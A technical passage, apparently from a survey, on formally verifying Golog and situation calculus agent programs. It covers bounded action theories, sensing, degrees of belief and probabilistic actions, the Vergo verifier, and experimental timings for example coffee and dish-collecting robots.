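The proof constructs a finite transition system that an ordinary model checker can process:

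1. Start with the initial state, which consists of the program, the environment and the full list of tuples in each fluent.
2. Take any state that still needs expanding. Try every possible step with the objects that already occur in the state and with a few that do not.
3. Compute the fluents of each successor from the successor state axioms.
4. If an existing state has the same remaining program and differs from the successor only in the names of objects, draw the transition to the existing state. Otherwise add the successor as a new state.
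5. Stop when every state has all its transitions.

Two states are isomorphic if a one-to-one renaming of objects turns one into the other while leaving the theory's named constants unchanged. Isomorphic states belong to the same isomorphism type, and if the fluents are bounded, there are only finitely many types.

A small case shows how many there are. Suppose the theory has a single fluent F with one argument, and F holds of at most two objects. If the theory names no object, only the number of objects in F matters, which gives three types. A constant c splits two of these, because c may or may not be in F. A picked value x divides them further, since x may be c, another object in F or an object that is neither:

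| F holds of | Types with c | Possible values of x | Types with c and x |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | c, outsider | 2 |
| c only | 1 | c, outsider | 2 |
| one other object | 1 | c, the object in F, outsider | 3 |
| c and one other object | 1 | c, the other object in F, outsider | 3 |
| two other objects | 1 | c, an object in F, outsider | 3 |
| **Total** | **5** | | **13** |

In the last row, it doesn't matter which of the two objects in F is x, because a renaming can swap them. A program with m possible remaining programs has at most 13m states.

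### The match must include the picked value

These thirteen types treat x as part of the state, but the procedure printed in the paper does not. It compares the remaining program, the fluents and the constants, and ignores the environment. Consider a box that contains a single item o, and the program

```
πx. ( inspect(x); InBox(x)?; take(x) )
```

Inspecting is always possible and changes nothing. The robot can take o out of the box after inspect(o), but it is stuck after inspecting any other object. In both cases the remaining program is InBox(x)?; take(x) and the fluents are the same, so the printed procedure merges the two states. If the procedure reaches the stuck state first, the finite system has no run on which the robot takes anything, and if it reaches the other state first, the robot can take something on every run. Both results are wrong because in the original program the robot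 can take something only after inspecting o.

The renaming must therefore also map each picked value to the value of the same variable in the other state. The theorem still holds with this correction, because the environment has a fixed number of entries and there are still finitely many types. The verifier can ignore a variable that no longer occurs in the remaining program, which merges more states.

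With the corrected match, the coffee robot has the following states if the theory names one person, Sue:

| Remaining program | Nobody waiting | One waiting | Two waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the whole loop | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| pickup and delivery | 2 | 5 | 15 | 22 |
| delivery | 2 | 5 | 15 | 22 |

Each entry counts the ways that Sue, the people in the queue and the customer p can be the same or different people. For instance, with one person waiting and the loop still to run, there are two cases, because that person either is Sue or is not. The total is 52 states, compared with 257,651 when a staff of fifty was listed by name. To check the service property, the verifier must also track whether the last action was Sue's request, the selection of Sue or something else, which brings the total to at most 3 × 52 = 156 states.

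The program, the action axioms and the initial database contain nothing specific to any one person, so swapping Sue with Joe turns every legal run into another legal run. Therefore, if the service property holds for Sue, it holds for all other employees, including those who join later. If the initial database listed Ann as already waiting, the property would have to be checked separately for her.

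### Following an object after it disappears

Requirements for programs have closed conditions, so they can follow a person only by name. The warehouse logic for theories can also follow unnamed objects while they are live, which requires a stricter match. Suppose a box always contains exactly one item, and the action swap(y) replaces it with another item y. All states are isomorphic, so a system with one state is enough for closed conditions. But in that system the item seems to stay in the box forever, so the formula "the item now in the box can be gone after the next step" is false.

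For theories, De Giacomo and colleagues therefore allow a merge only if the renaming leaves all objects of the current state unchanged. The procedure then builds two states, one with item o and one with item n, and alternates between them. The formula is true in this system, as it should be.

But a system with two items cannot correctly evaluate "three different items can be in the box one after another". The original logic cannot express this requirement, because the first item is no longer live when the third arrives. *On First-Order mu-Calculus over Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Calvanese and De Giacomo, 2016) shows that verification over bounded theories stays decidable even if formulas may follow objects that have disappeared. The finite system must then depend on the number of quantified variables in the formula. For example, a formula with three variables needs a system with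 at least three items.

*First-order μ-calculus over generic transition systems and applications to the situation calculus* (Calvanese, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) compares three versions of the logic that differ in how they quantify over objects across states. It extends decidability to the most general version and proves that all three are equally expressive over action theories. An action theory keeps no information about an object that has left all fluents, so it treats a returning object like a new one. It is now possible to require that a shipped item can come back, which the original logic could not state directly.

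This freedom does not extend to first-order LTL, where verification is undecidable if formulas can follow objects that have disappeared. De Giacomo and colleagues link the difference to whether a formula can single out special runs and impose further requirements only on those runs.

### Compiling the program into the theory

A second approach, which works for many programs, encodes the program in the action theory. It adds a fluent PCEnv(δ, v, s), which records that δ is the remaining program and v the environment in situation s. Each action's precondition then also requires that the recorded program can perform the action. The result is an ordinary action theory whose executable sequences are exactly those of the program, and any verifier for bounded theories can process it.

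This works for mu-calculus formulas if the program is situation-determined, meaning that the actions performed so far always determine the remaining program. The coffee robot and its environment have this property, since the environment makes all the requests and the robot performs all other actions. Two identical robots sharing a queue do not have it, because after selectRequest(sue) either robot may be the one that has to fetch her coffee. Adding the robot as an argument to each action solves the problem.

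The program (a; a) | (a; b) is not situation-determined. After the first a, the remaining program is either a or b, depending on the branch. PCEnv then holds of both, so the compiled theory allows either action next, just like the program a; (a | b). The formula from the section on temporal logics that distinguishes these two programs, ⟨−⟩[−]P ∧ ⟨−⟩[−]¬P, is true of the original program but false in the compiled theory. Compilation still preserves the sequences of actions the program can perform, which is enough to find violations of a safety property.

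Even a situation-determined program can cause trouble if it picks an object only for a test:

```
πx. ( ¬Broken(x)?; ring )
```

After ring, nothing remains to be done, so the remaining program is determined. But the environment still contains x, which may be any object that is not broken, so PCEnv holds of infinitely many environments and the compiled theory is unbounded. To avoid this, we can reset each variable to a fixed constant as soon as the remaining program no longer contains it.

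Compilation can also help when the original theory is unbounded. For example, a theory may allow a robot to put any number of items on a shelf, while the robot's program always removes one before adding the next. The decidability theorem for programs does not apply here because it requires a bounded theory. The compiled theory excludes action sequences that the program never performs, so it may be bounded, and the test described above can check whether it is.

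### Choosing between the two kinds of restriction

*Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* lists bounded theories beside the acyclic and flat ones as decidable cases. They limit different things:

| | Acyclic or flat theory, ground program | Program over a bounded theory |
|---|---|---|
| Objects the program can pick | a fixed list | any object |
| Size of a fluent | unlimited, even infinite | at most b tuples |
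| Conditions | C2 | all of first-order logic |
| Effects | restricted dependencies between fluents | any that respect the bound |
| Requirements | CTL* over closed sentences | mu-calculus over closed sentences |
| How to check the restriction | inspect the axioms | prove a bound or test a proposed b |

Neither kind contains the other. The agent that moves virtual machines needs a ground program because its initial database doesn't specify how many processes run on vm, so no b is certain to be large enough. The same is true for an explosion with an unknown number of victims. A warehouse that receives new items every day needs a bounded theory because nobody can list the items in advance.

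If a program acts on a short list of objects and its fluents hold of nothing else, both methods apply. A complete initial database then makes the ground construction manageable. The bounded construction gains little, because it cannot merge states by renaming objects that the theory names. The fixpoint methods have a verification tool, Claßen's Vergo, whereas in 2016 De Giacomo and colleagues still described one for bounded theories as future work.

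A program that can pick any object and lets its fluents hold for an unlimited number of objects can simulate a Turing machine, so verification is undecidable without restricting one of the two. For the robot that collects dishes, the programmer can restrict picks to a fixed list of dishes and rooms, or limit how many dishes may be dirty at once. The list becomes incomplete when somebody buys a new plate, and a large party can leave more dirty dishes than the limit allows.

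## Verifying agents that sense, hold beliefs or act under chance

So far, every test in a program has had a definite answer in each model, and the program took whichever branch was right there. A real robot can take only the branch that it knows to be right. Suppose Sue's office is on the left or the right side of the corridor, and the coffee robot runs this program:

```
if OfficeLeft(sue) then deliverLeft
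                   else deliverRight
```

The action deliverLeft is possible only if Sue's office is on the left, deliverRight only if it is not, and both make Served true. The initial database does not specify the side, so the robot's axioms entail neither OfficeLeft(sue) nor its negation. In every model one of the two branches works and Sue gets her coffee, so F Served is valid. But the robot cannot run the program because it doesn't know which of the two actions is possible. The methods described so far do not detect this problem because they examine each model separately.

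### Runs that the agent can choose

De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues (2015), in *Progression and Verification of Situation Calculus Agents with Bounded Beliefs*, use an abstract version of this example to introduce online executions. In such a run, the agent performs an action only if its theory entails that the action is possible. Their property language is a mu-calculus in which ⟨−⟩ ranges over these actions only, and the basic condition holds(φ) means that the theory entails φ at that point. If the two deliveries are the only actions, the results are

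```
all possible actions     μZ. Served ∨ ⟨−⟩Z            true
online executions        μZ. holds(Served) ∨ ⟨−⟩Z     false
```

Ignorance can therefore jam an agent just as an impossible action can.

Some plans work despite missing knowledge. In a factory example, one item is either heavy or fragile, and the controller doesn't know which. Robot R1 can move heavy items, and robot R2 can move fragile ones. Either robot may try to move the item, but nothing happens if the wrong one tries. Shipping requires an item at the dock.

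| After | Where the item is if heavy | Where it is if fragile | Can the controller ship? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | storage | storage | no |
| R1 tries to move it to the dock | dock | storage | no |
| R2 tries to move it to the dock | dock | dock | yes |

The table also shows how the verifier updates the agent's knowledge, a step called progression. In general, expressing the updated knowledge requires second-order logic. For bounded theories, De Giacomo and colleagues rewrite the initial database as a finite disjunction of complete descriptions, like the two middle columns, and update each one separately. Each state of their finite transition system is such a disjunction, and the verifier merges states that differ only in the names of objects.

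The approach has two limits that matter for the coffee robot. First, an exogenous action can occur only if the agent knows that it is possible, which De Giacomo and colleagues concede may be too strong. If the robot doesn't know whether its queue has a free place, its online runs contain no requests, so the service property is trivially true. Second, the theorems concern action theories, and they left the extension to programs for future work. Compiling the program into the theory, as in the previous section, suggests a way to extend them, but the compiled program can act in a case where an interpreter may not. Given "if φ then wait else wait", the compiled robot may wait without knowing φ, whereas an interpreter that has to evaluate φ first is stuck.

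### Sensor readings

The robot in the corridor needs a sensor. A sensing action leaves the world unchanged and returns 1 or 0, and an axiom states what the result means:

```
SF(readSign, s)  ≡  OfficeLeft(sue, s)
```

If the robot performs readSign first, it knows which branch to take whatever the reading is, so it serves Sue on every online run.

A verifier doesn't have the readings in advance, so it must consider all those that could occur. The obvious rule, which allows any reading consistent with the axioms and the earlier readings, can admit runs that no model contains. De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues discuss a known example in *LTL Verification of Online Executions with Sensing in Bounded Situation Calculus*. An agent chops at a tree and can check whether it has fallen. The agent knows that some finite number of chops will fell the tree, but knows no upper limit. The reading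 "still standing" is therefore consistent after any number of chops, and the rule admits a run in which the agent chops forever and the tree never falls. No model contains this run, because each model fixes the number of chops needed to fell the tree.

They prove that the rule is correct if the initial database is in first-order logic, which cannot express "some finite number". The proof uses compactness: an infinite set of first-order formulas is consistent if all its finite subsets are. Because the argument deals with one infinite run at a time, it covers LTL but not the mu-calculus. In their example, an agent grabs sweets from an endless stream and has a bag of limited size. It must satisfy

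```
GF holds(∃x.Grabbed(x))  ⊃  GF holds(∃x.(Eaten(x) ∨ Discarded(x)))
```

since it cannot go on grabbing sweets forever without eating or discarding any.

### The bound has to cover what the agent considers possible

The conclusion of both papers, that verification is decidable for every bounded theory, is too general because an agent's knowledge can contain unlimited information even if each model contains very little.

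Suppose exactly one of infinitely many lockers contains a parcel, and the robot doesn't know which. Let Flag be a fluent that is false at the start, and take three actions:

```
mark(x)      if the parcel is in x, makes Flag true     possible if ¬(Parcel(x) ∧ Flag)
unmark(x)    if the parcel is in x, makes Flag false    possible if Parcel(x) ⊃ Flag
checkZero    changes nothing                            possible if ¬Flag
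```

The theory is bounded because Parcel always holds of one locker. After mark(3) and mark(8), the robot knows that Flag is true exactly if the parcel is in locker 3 or 8, so its knowledge records which lockers it has marked. It knows that unmark(x) is possible only for a marked locker, and that checkZero is possible only when no locker is marked. The number of marked lockers is therefore a counter that the robot can increase, decrease and test for zero. A second flag gives a second counter, and two counters can simulate a Turing machine. So no algorithm can decide in every case whether an online run reaches holds(Halt). The published proofs assume that bounded theories fall into finitely many classes up to renaming, but "the parcel is in one of these k lockers" belongs to a different class for each k.

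*Bounded Epistemic Situation Calculus Theories*, an earlier paper by De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi, has the condition that is missing here. It limits the number of tuples that the agent thinks may belong to a fluent. This excludes the lockers, any of which may hold the parcel, but allows the factory, where the controller knows the item by name and is unsure only of two properties. The two later theorems hold under this condition because the agent then starts with a finite list of possible states, an ordinary action turns each of them into one new state, and a sensor reading can only remove some.

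The earlier paper also adds knowledge to the language. Knows φ is true if φ holds in all situations that the agent considers possible. Mu-calculus formulas may combine it freely with conditions on the real world, as long as the scope of a quantifier over objects never extends across a step. With the stricter bound, verification is decidable for all such formulas.

In the worked example, a hunter visits one dungeon after another without limit. Each is a grid of 64 squares with a monster, a "wumpus", on an unknown square, and the hunter can smell whether it is on an adjacent one. On entering a new dungeon the hunter forgets the previous one, which keeps the number of possibilities small. One of the properties that De Giacomo and colleagues list is

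```
AG( AliveW  ⊃  EF Knows(¬AliveW) )
```

One listed property is that while the wumpus is alive, the hunter can still reach a point where the wumpus is known to be dead. Another is that a living wumpus may kill the hunter. The two are compatible only because the printed preconditions let a dead hunter keep shooting.

The programmer has to prove the stricter bound separately for actions with hidden outcomes. De Giacomo and colleagues assert that this bound holds forever if the agent initially considers only a few facts possible and the theory keeps each fluent small. This is true if the agent can observe every outcome. But suppose a gripper tries to replace the parcel on a shelf with a new one and sometimes fails without the robot noticing. After ten attempts, each with a new parcel, any of the ten may be on the shelf, and the number of possibilities keeps growing with each attempt.

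### Knowledge-based programs in description logic

Zarrieß and Claßen extended their work on description logic to programs that sense and test their own knowledge in 2015. The tests are in ALCOK, which adds an operator K for "known" to ALCO. It can distinguish two conditions that a robot with dirty dishes should not confuse:

```
(K ∃carries.Dirty)(robot)      the robot knows that it carries something dirty
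(∃Kcarries.KDirty)(robot)      there is a thing that it knows it carries and knows to be dirty
```

The robot can tell which dish to wash only in the second case. *Verifying Belief-Based Programs via Symbolic Dynamic Programming*, by Liu, Huang and colleagues, lists this work among those that verify LTL-like properties by reducing an infinite system to a finite one.

Verification is undecidable in general for Golog programs with sensing, so the reduction depends on restrictions. It is easiest to see for ground programs with local effects, where the construction from types and net effects yields finitely many descriptions of the world. The robot's knowledge is then the set of descriptions that its sensor readings have not ruled out. With n descriptions there are at most 2ⁿ such sets, so tracking knowledge can add another exponential increase in the number of states, but the system remains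 finite.

### Actions with chance outcomes

Knowledge as described so far is all or nothing, and no outcome is more likely than another. Decision-theoretic Golog (DTGolog) adds actions with random outcomes, and rewards. Suppose each attempt to pick up a cup succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others:

```
while ¬HoldingCoffee do pickupCoffee
```

The LTL formula F HoldingCoffee is false, because on one run every attempt fails. That run has probability zero. In PCTL, a version of CTL that replaces the quantifiers over runs with probabilities, the programmer can require

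```
P=1    [ F HoldingCoffee ]         true
P≥0.99 [ F≤2 HoldingCoffee ]       true, since 1 − 0.1² = 0.99
```

where F≤2 means "within two steps". The probabilities do the work of a fairness assumption here, and like one they may be wrong about the real robot: if the gripper is broken, all attempts fail together.

If the program also leaves choices open, the result is a Markov decision process (MDP). A policy fixes the choices, chance determines the outcomes, and the requirement must hold under every policy. Claßen and Zarrieß showed in *Decidable Verification of Decision-Theoretic Golog* (2017) how to verify PCTL-like properties of such programs. According to Liu and colleagues, this method too produces a finite abstraction, which a probabilistic model checker such as PRISM or Storm can process. As with acyclic theories, the restrictions are on the form of the action theory and the program.

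### Degrees of belief

Belief programs have noisy actions and sensors, and their tests concern how strongly the robot believes something. In the main example of *On the Verification of Belief Programs*, a robot moves along a line and looks for coffee at position 2. Initially, it believes that it is at position 0 or 1, with probability ½ each. The action east(1) moves it one unit or not at all, again with probability ½ each, and the robot cannot observe which. After one action, it assigns probability ¼ to position 0, ½ to position 1 and ¼ to position 2.

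Now its coffee sensor gives a positive reading. To update the belief, we multiply the probability of each position by the chance of a positive reading there, then divide by the total, 0.25:

| Position | Belief before the reading | Chance of a positive reading | Product | Belief after the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.8 |

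A test such as B(h = 2) ≥ 0.75 now succeeds. But the program in the example loops while B(h = 2) < 1, and with these sensor figures the belief never reaches 1, because no reading rules out position 1 and no move is certain to leave it. A second positive reading raises the belief to 0.97 and a third to 0.996. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 would not end the loop unless the program also made the test right after a reading. As written, the program makes the test only at the start and right after a move, when the belief is at most 0.5 because the robot is equally likely to have moved or stayed where it was.

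In the original example the robot can become certain, because its own model of the sensor is wrong. It takes the sensor to be perfect, so one positive reading is enough for B(h = 2) = 1. If its other beliefs were accurate, it would be in the wrong place one time in five after this reading. The authors' variant of PCTL can express that the robot almost surely becomes certain:

```
P=1 [ F B(h = 2 : 1) ]
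```

It cannot express that the robot's belief is then true, because its basic conditions are only about beliefs. A verifier could therefore approve a program that leaves the robot confident in a false belief.

### Why context-free effects do not help

The robot's actual position is a single number, and in many belief programs it can take only finitely many values. Its belief can still take infinitely many. Suppose the world has two states, p is the robot's degree of belief in the first, and it has two actions whose outcomes it cannot observe:

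```
zero    leaves the first state with probability ½       p becomes p/2
one     leaves the second state with probability ½      p becomes (1 + p)/2
```

If the robot starts with p = 0 and performs the actions one, zero and one, its belief goes through ½, ¼ and ⅝. In binary, ⅝ is 0.101, whose digits are the actions with the latest first, so the belief encodes the whole history even though the world has only two states.

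The undecidability proof uses probabilistic automata, finite automata that move to a random next state on each letter. No algorithm can decide for all of them whether some word leads to an accepting state with at least a given probability. The corresponding belief program has one action for each letter and repeatedly chooses among them. The robot never observes the state, so its belief always equals the automaton's probability distribution over states. Deciding whether the robot can come to believe, with at least the given probability, that the state is accepting would therefore decide the question about the automaton.

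An action's effect is simply that the state becomes y, where y is an argument chosen by chance. This is context-free, since it doesn't depend on the current state. The chance of each y does depend on it, but this dependence belongs to a separate likelihood axiom, which the restriction on effects leaves alone. The paper maps out the combinations:

| Likelihoods | Effects | Verification |
|---|---|---|
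| unrestricted | context-free | undecidable |
| context-free | local-effect | undecidable |
| context-free | context-free | open in 2022 |

Context-free likelihoods are a severe restriction, since they exclude sensors altogether. A sensor whose readings don't depend on the world is useless.

Planning under uncertainty faces the same obstacle. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the decision maker receives observations instead of seeing the state. Running a belief program generates a POMDP whose observations are the robot's belief distributions, so a policy must choose the same action whenever the belief is the same. Without a limit on the number of steps, the best achievable probability in a POMDP is not computable in general, and the same is true of belief programs.

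### Searching one step further at a time

With a limit on the number of steps, the calculation becomes feasible. Liu and colleagues adapt symbolic dynamic programming, a method for solving POMDPs whose states are first-order formulas. Like CHECKEU, the algorithm works backwards from a goal through the characteristic graph, but each label now also carries a probability:

1. Give the goal probability 1 at every node.
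2. For each action and each observation it may produce, compute the pre-image. Multiply by the likelihood of each outcome, and add up the outcomes that the robot cannot tell apart.
3. Combine the results for the different observations, and keep one set of labels for each way of acting.
4. Evaluate all sets in the initial state and take the highest probability. If it exceeds the permitted limit, report a violation. Otherwise go back one more step.

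There are infinitely many possible beliefs, but only a few observations matter at each step. For the coffee robot there are three: it has moved, the sensor reads positive, or the sensor reads negative.

The test program lets the robot choose freely between moving and sensing until it is certain that h = 2. The robot believes that it starts at 0. This time the sensor is perfect, and a move covers one unit with probability 0.8 and two units with probability 0.2. The requirement is that the robot becomes certain with probability at most 0.1. It needs at least two actions to become certain, and it can do so by moving and then sensing. The reading is positive if the move covered two units, which has probability 0.2. This exceeds the 0.1 limit, so the algorithm reports a violation. The initial database allows any real position up to 0, and the violation occurs if the robot actually starts at 0.

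If the first reading is negative, the robot knows that it is at 1 and can use two more steps to move and sense again, which raises the probability to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84. No policy achieves a higher probability, because a robot that jumps over position 2 can't go back. The probability therefore never exceeds a limit of 0.9, but the algorithm cannot confirm this, because it returns "unknown" whenever it finds no violation within the given number of steps. The theorem that it reports a violation exactly when there is one holds only if that number is large enough. The algorithm also cannot check a minimum probability, such as "the robot becomes certain with probability at least 0.8 whatever it chooses", which Liu and colleagues leave to future work.

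They tested a prototype on this one domain, on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. One version rewrites formulas to detect equivalent ones and save space. The printed table appears to have its column labels the wrong way round, and with the labels exchanged to agree with the text, the results are

| Steps | Sets of labels, plain version | Sets of labels, space-saving version | Time, plain | Time, space-saving |
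|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 0.04 s | 6 s |
| 3 | 42 | 22 | 0.05 s | 42 s |
| 4 | 1,806 | 132 | 0.5 s | 328 s |
| 5 | out of memory | out of memory | | |

Four steps happen to be enough to find the 0.84, but they would be far too few for a robot that starts ten units from the coffee.

*Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* avoids the search by separating the noise from the program's logic. The programmer writes an abstract program without chance and maps each of its actions to a small noisy program. For example, "go to the coffee" might map to a loop of moves and sensor readings. If a suitable bisimulation connects the two levels, they are equivalent, and non-probabilistic methods can reason about the abstract program. Someone still has to prove the bisimulation, but the proof concerns the short programs behind the individual actions and their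 effects on the robot's beliefs. The programmer can reuse those actions in other programs.

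## Running a verifier and reading its result

Few of the methods described so far exist as software. The main exception is Vergo, which Claßen started while working on a doctoral thesis completed in 2013.

### What Vergo does

The user describes the domain in a Prolog file that contains the fluents, the actions, the program and a list of named properties. Prolog is a programming language based on logic. Vergo writes formulas as Prolog terms, with + for "or", * for "and" and - for "not", so that "every X is clean or in the kitchen" becomes `all(X, clean(X) + inKitchen(X))`. Three commands are enough to check a property of the coffee robot:

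```
?- [coffee_bat_fct].                         load the file
?- construct_characteristic_graph(main).     build the characteristic graph
?- verify(main, prop4, Truth).               check one property
```

Vergo uses Prolog only to rewrite formulas, for instance in regression, and calls a first-order theorem prover whenever it needs to check what follows from the axioms. The default prover is E, and the user can switch to Vampire. Many other Golog interpreters let Prolog do this reasoning too. Prolog treats any statement it cannot prove as false, so if the file doesn't mention whether the robot holds coffee, Prolog concludes that it holds none. A verifier must not do this, because its result would then cover only one of the possible initial states.

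Besides running the fixpoint computation, Vergo can build the finite transition system from types and effects if the theory is local-effect or acyclic. A general prover may never finish the required consistency checks, so Vergo can call a solver for two-variable logic instead. Vergo's built-in model checker covers CTL, which cannot express fairness assumptions. Vergo can also call the model checker NuSMV, but this saves little time because Vergo has to list all the states first.

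The software is maintained on a small scale. *vergo 0.1.1* (2025) is an archived release from January 2025, with its development status listed as "Active". Claßen describes the code as permanently in progress and the algorithms as proofs of concept, and he refers new users to the source code and examples. None of the examples verifies a program over an acyclic theory.

Vergo's documentation lists no verification method for flat theories, bounded theories or programs with chance outcomes. De Giacomo and colleagues proved that verification is decidable for ConGolog programs over bounded theories, but nobody appears to have published a verifier for them. Claßen points out that the coffee robot belongs to this class. Vergo is therefore not guaranteed to finish on the coffee robot, even though a method with that guarantee exists.

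Other tools have narrower uses. They include the proof assistant and the Hoare-style prover described earlier, and a system for games in the situation calculus that Kmiec and Lespérance presented in 2014. According to Claßen, this system needs a completely known initial state and does not detect by itself that a fixpoint computation has converged.

### Keeping the labels short

Regression lengthens formulas quickly, and Claßen's first implementation failed on even the smallest examples. Once the labels reached a certain size, the prover could not decide within a day whether two of them were equivalent, although memory had not run out. Other provers had the same trouble. Deeply nested quantifiers, as well as the length of the formulas, seemed to slow them down.

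The remedy, which comes from hardware verification, is the binary decision diagram. It represents a propositional formula as a series of yes-or-no questions about its atomic statements, always in the same order. Identical parts appear only once, and questions whose answer makes no difference are left out. Equivalent formulas therefore have the same diagram, so they can be tested for equivalence by simply comparing their diagrams.

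These diagrams have no quantifiers. Claßen therefore adapts a technique by Sanner and Boutilier that moves quantifiers inwards as far as possible and treats each quantified part that remains as an atomic statement. Here is Claßen's example with dishes filled in:

```
∃x ( Dirty(x) ∨ ∀y ( Dirty(x) ∧ Chipped(x) ∧ ¬Dirty(y) ) )

   move the quantifiers inwards

∃x Dirty(x)  ∨  ( ∃x (Dirty(x) ∧ Chipped(x))  ∧  ∀y ¬Dirty(y) )

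   write A for ∃x Dirty(x) and B for ∃x (Dirty(x) ∧ Chipped(x))

A  ∨  ( B ∧ ¬A )
```

The last part became ¬A because "everything is not dirty" is the negation of "something is dirty". The diagram asks about A first:

```
A?   yes →  true
     no  →  B?   yes →  true
                 no  →  false
```

The diagram tests B only if A is false, so it doesn't need to test A again. It now represents A ∨ B. The diagram treats A and B as unrelated, so Vergo uses the prover to check whether one entails the other. A chipped dirty dish is a dirty dish, so B entails A, and the label simplifies to "something is dirty".

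Another rule removes quantifiers completely by turning ∃x (x = cup ∧ Dirty(x)) into Dirty(cup). This helps because regression produces many such equations when it compares the arguments of actions. Each round also regresses the labels of the previous round, so any redundancy left in a label would multiply.

### The experiments of 2018

Claßen tested the fixpoint method on the coffee robot and the robot that collects dishes, with a limit of 300 seconds per check. The computer had a 2.7 GHz processor and 16 GB of memory. There were eight properties. The answers in the last column follow from the printed axioms:

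| Robot | Property | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 1 | Can the queue be empty after the first action? | yes |
| Coffee | 2 | Can the queue stay empty until the robot holds coffee? | undetermined |
| Coffee | 3 | Can the robot go on forever without selecting a request? | yes |
| Dishes | 1 | Can cup 1 be dirty in room 1 from the start and forever? | no |
| Dishes | 2 | Will cup 1 be clean in room 1 at some point? | yes |
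| Dishes | 3 | Is cup 1 certain to become dirty in room 1? | no |
| Dishes | 4 | Can cup 1 become dirty somewhere? | yes |
| Dishes | 5 | Is some dish certain to become dirty somewhere? | no |

For the coffee robot, the only thing that varied was the number of places in the queue. All times are in milliseconds:

| Places | Property 1 | Property 2 | Property 3 | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 358 | 270 | 65 |
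| 2 | 162 | 563 | 1,706 | 65 |
| 3 | 400 | 704 | 45,250 | 65 |
| 5 | 797 | 678 | over 300 s | 65 |
| 10 | 3,949 | 1,238 | over 300 s | 66 |

The graph has three nodes however long the queue is, so it always takes the same time to build. The difficulty lies in the formulas. For property 3, the idling property, a queue with ten places needs only eleven conditions in principle. But each condition needs a quantifier for every person in the queue, and the verifier has to detect when two long formulas express the same condition. With five places, it could no longer do so in time.

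The dish robot behaves differently:

| Rooms | Dishes | Property 1 | Property 2 | Property 3 | Property 4 | Property 5 | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 89 | 39 | 92 | 158 | 361 | 23 |
| 1 | 2 | 98 | 39 | 84 | 171 | 635 | 26 |
| 1 | 3 | 100 | 40 | 85 | 181 | 909 | 40 |
| 2 | 1 | 134 | 50 | 115 | 229 | 635 | 43 |
| 2 | 2 | 144 | 50 | 119 | 269 | 1,111 | 89 |
| 2 | 3 | 145 | 51 | 122 | 261 | 1,451 | 151 |
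| 3 | 1 | 180 | 58 | 140 | 283 | 911 | 108 |
| 3 | 2 | 194 | 62 | 158 | 346 | 1,531 | 243 |
| 3 | 3 | 186 | 62 | 160 | 353 | 2,054 | 429 |
| 5 | 5 | 300 | 92 | 222 | 526 | 5,282 | 4,492 |
| 10 | 10 | 589 | 214 | 459 | 1,106 | over 300 s | 162,798 |

Here the graph becomes slow to build. Every pick is a choice from a fixed list, so each combination of a dish and a room gets its own edge. With ten dishes and ten rooms, the graph has 11 nodes but 1,230 edges, and Vergo takes almost three minutes to build it. Once it is built, properties 1 to 4 take about a second or less each, but property 5 reaches the time limit.

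These times are not very impressive, because the properties are easy. Nothing is dirty at the start, which immediately settles the first dish property and the second, which is its negation. Claßen introduces the paper with two requirements that are more useful, that the robot eventually serves every coffee request and that no dirty dish stays in a room forever. Neither is among the eight, and the property language of the 2018 version cannot express "whenever somebody asks, the robot later serves them" because it doesn't allow one quantifier over runs inside another.

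The programs are also tiny. The coffee robot has four actions of its own and two fluents. Claßen concedes the examples may look like toys, but adds that they are fairly representative of the tasks the research group's household robot, Caesar, can perform.

Claßen also tried the finite construction and found it far from competitive, because it builds the whole system, whereas the fixpoint method explores only what matters for the property. Later figures point the same way. For *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments*, Vergo built such systems for a more detailed dish robot and computed a strategy for it:

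| Rooms | Dishes | States | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 22 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 109 | 69.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 150 | 155.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 483 | 1,885.7 |
| 1 | 3 | | over 2 hours |
| 2 | 2 | | over 2 hours |
| 3 | 2 | | over 2 hours |

The two experiments aren't directly comparable, since this one includes the robot's location, preconditions for all actions and the search for a strategy. Its initial database also leaves open which dishes are dirty. Vergo starts with as few types as possible and splits a state in two when it needs the truth value of a condition that the axioms don't determine. This avoids constructing irrelevant types, but Vergo still couldn't handle two rooms and two dishes.

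### Reading the answer

In the last step of the fixpoint method, the prover tries to derive a condition ψ from the initial database. If it fails, the user should also run the prover on ¬ψ, because a property that doesn't follow may be false in every possible initial state or only in some.

**If the property follows**, it is still worth asking about ¬ψ, since an inconsistent database entails both ψ and ¬ψ. The user should then break the program on purpose and run the verifier again. Dish property 2 still comes out true if we replace the dish robot's program with one that never leaves the kitchen, so verifying that property did not test the robot. The user should also check that the program cannot jam.

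**The negation follows.** For a requirement on all runs, this means that every possible initial state allows a violation, and the user needs to see one. The labels contain it. Suppose that the coffee robot has a queue of two, starts with empty hands, and must never be carrying coffee while the queue is full. The search for a violation gives the start node v0 these labels, where H again stands for HoldingCoffee:

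| Round | Label of v0 |
|---|---|
| 0 | H ∧ Full |
| 1 | H ∧ ¬Empty |
| 2 | H |
| 3 | H ∨ Full |
| 4 | H ∨ ¬Empty |
| 5 | ⊤ |

The initial state, with an empty queue and no coffee, satisfies the label for the first time in round 5, so the shortest violation takes five actions. To find it, we choose at each step an action that leads to a configuration covered by the previous round's label at the new node. One result is

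```
requestCoffee(sue), selectRequest(sue), pickupCoffee,
requestCoffee(joe), requestCoffee(ann)
```

The verifier has to keep the labels from every round for this, not just those from the last. Before changing the program, the user should check whether the run could happen in the real office. If it couldn't, an axiom is too permissive. If it could but nobody would mind, the requirement is too strict.

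The initial theory may entail neither the condition the verifier returns nor its negation, as happens with coffee property 2. The fixpoint computation for this property returns HoldingCoffee. The robot has to select a request before it can pick up coffee, and it can't do that while the queue stays empty, so the property holds only if the robot starts with a cup. Claßen's printed initial theory states that the queue is empty but doesn't mention coffee.

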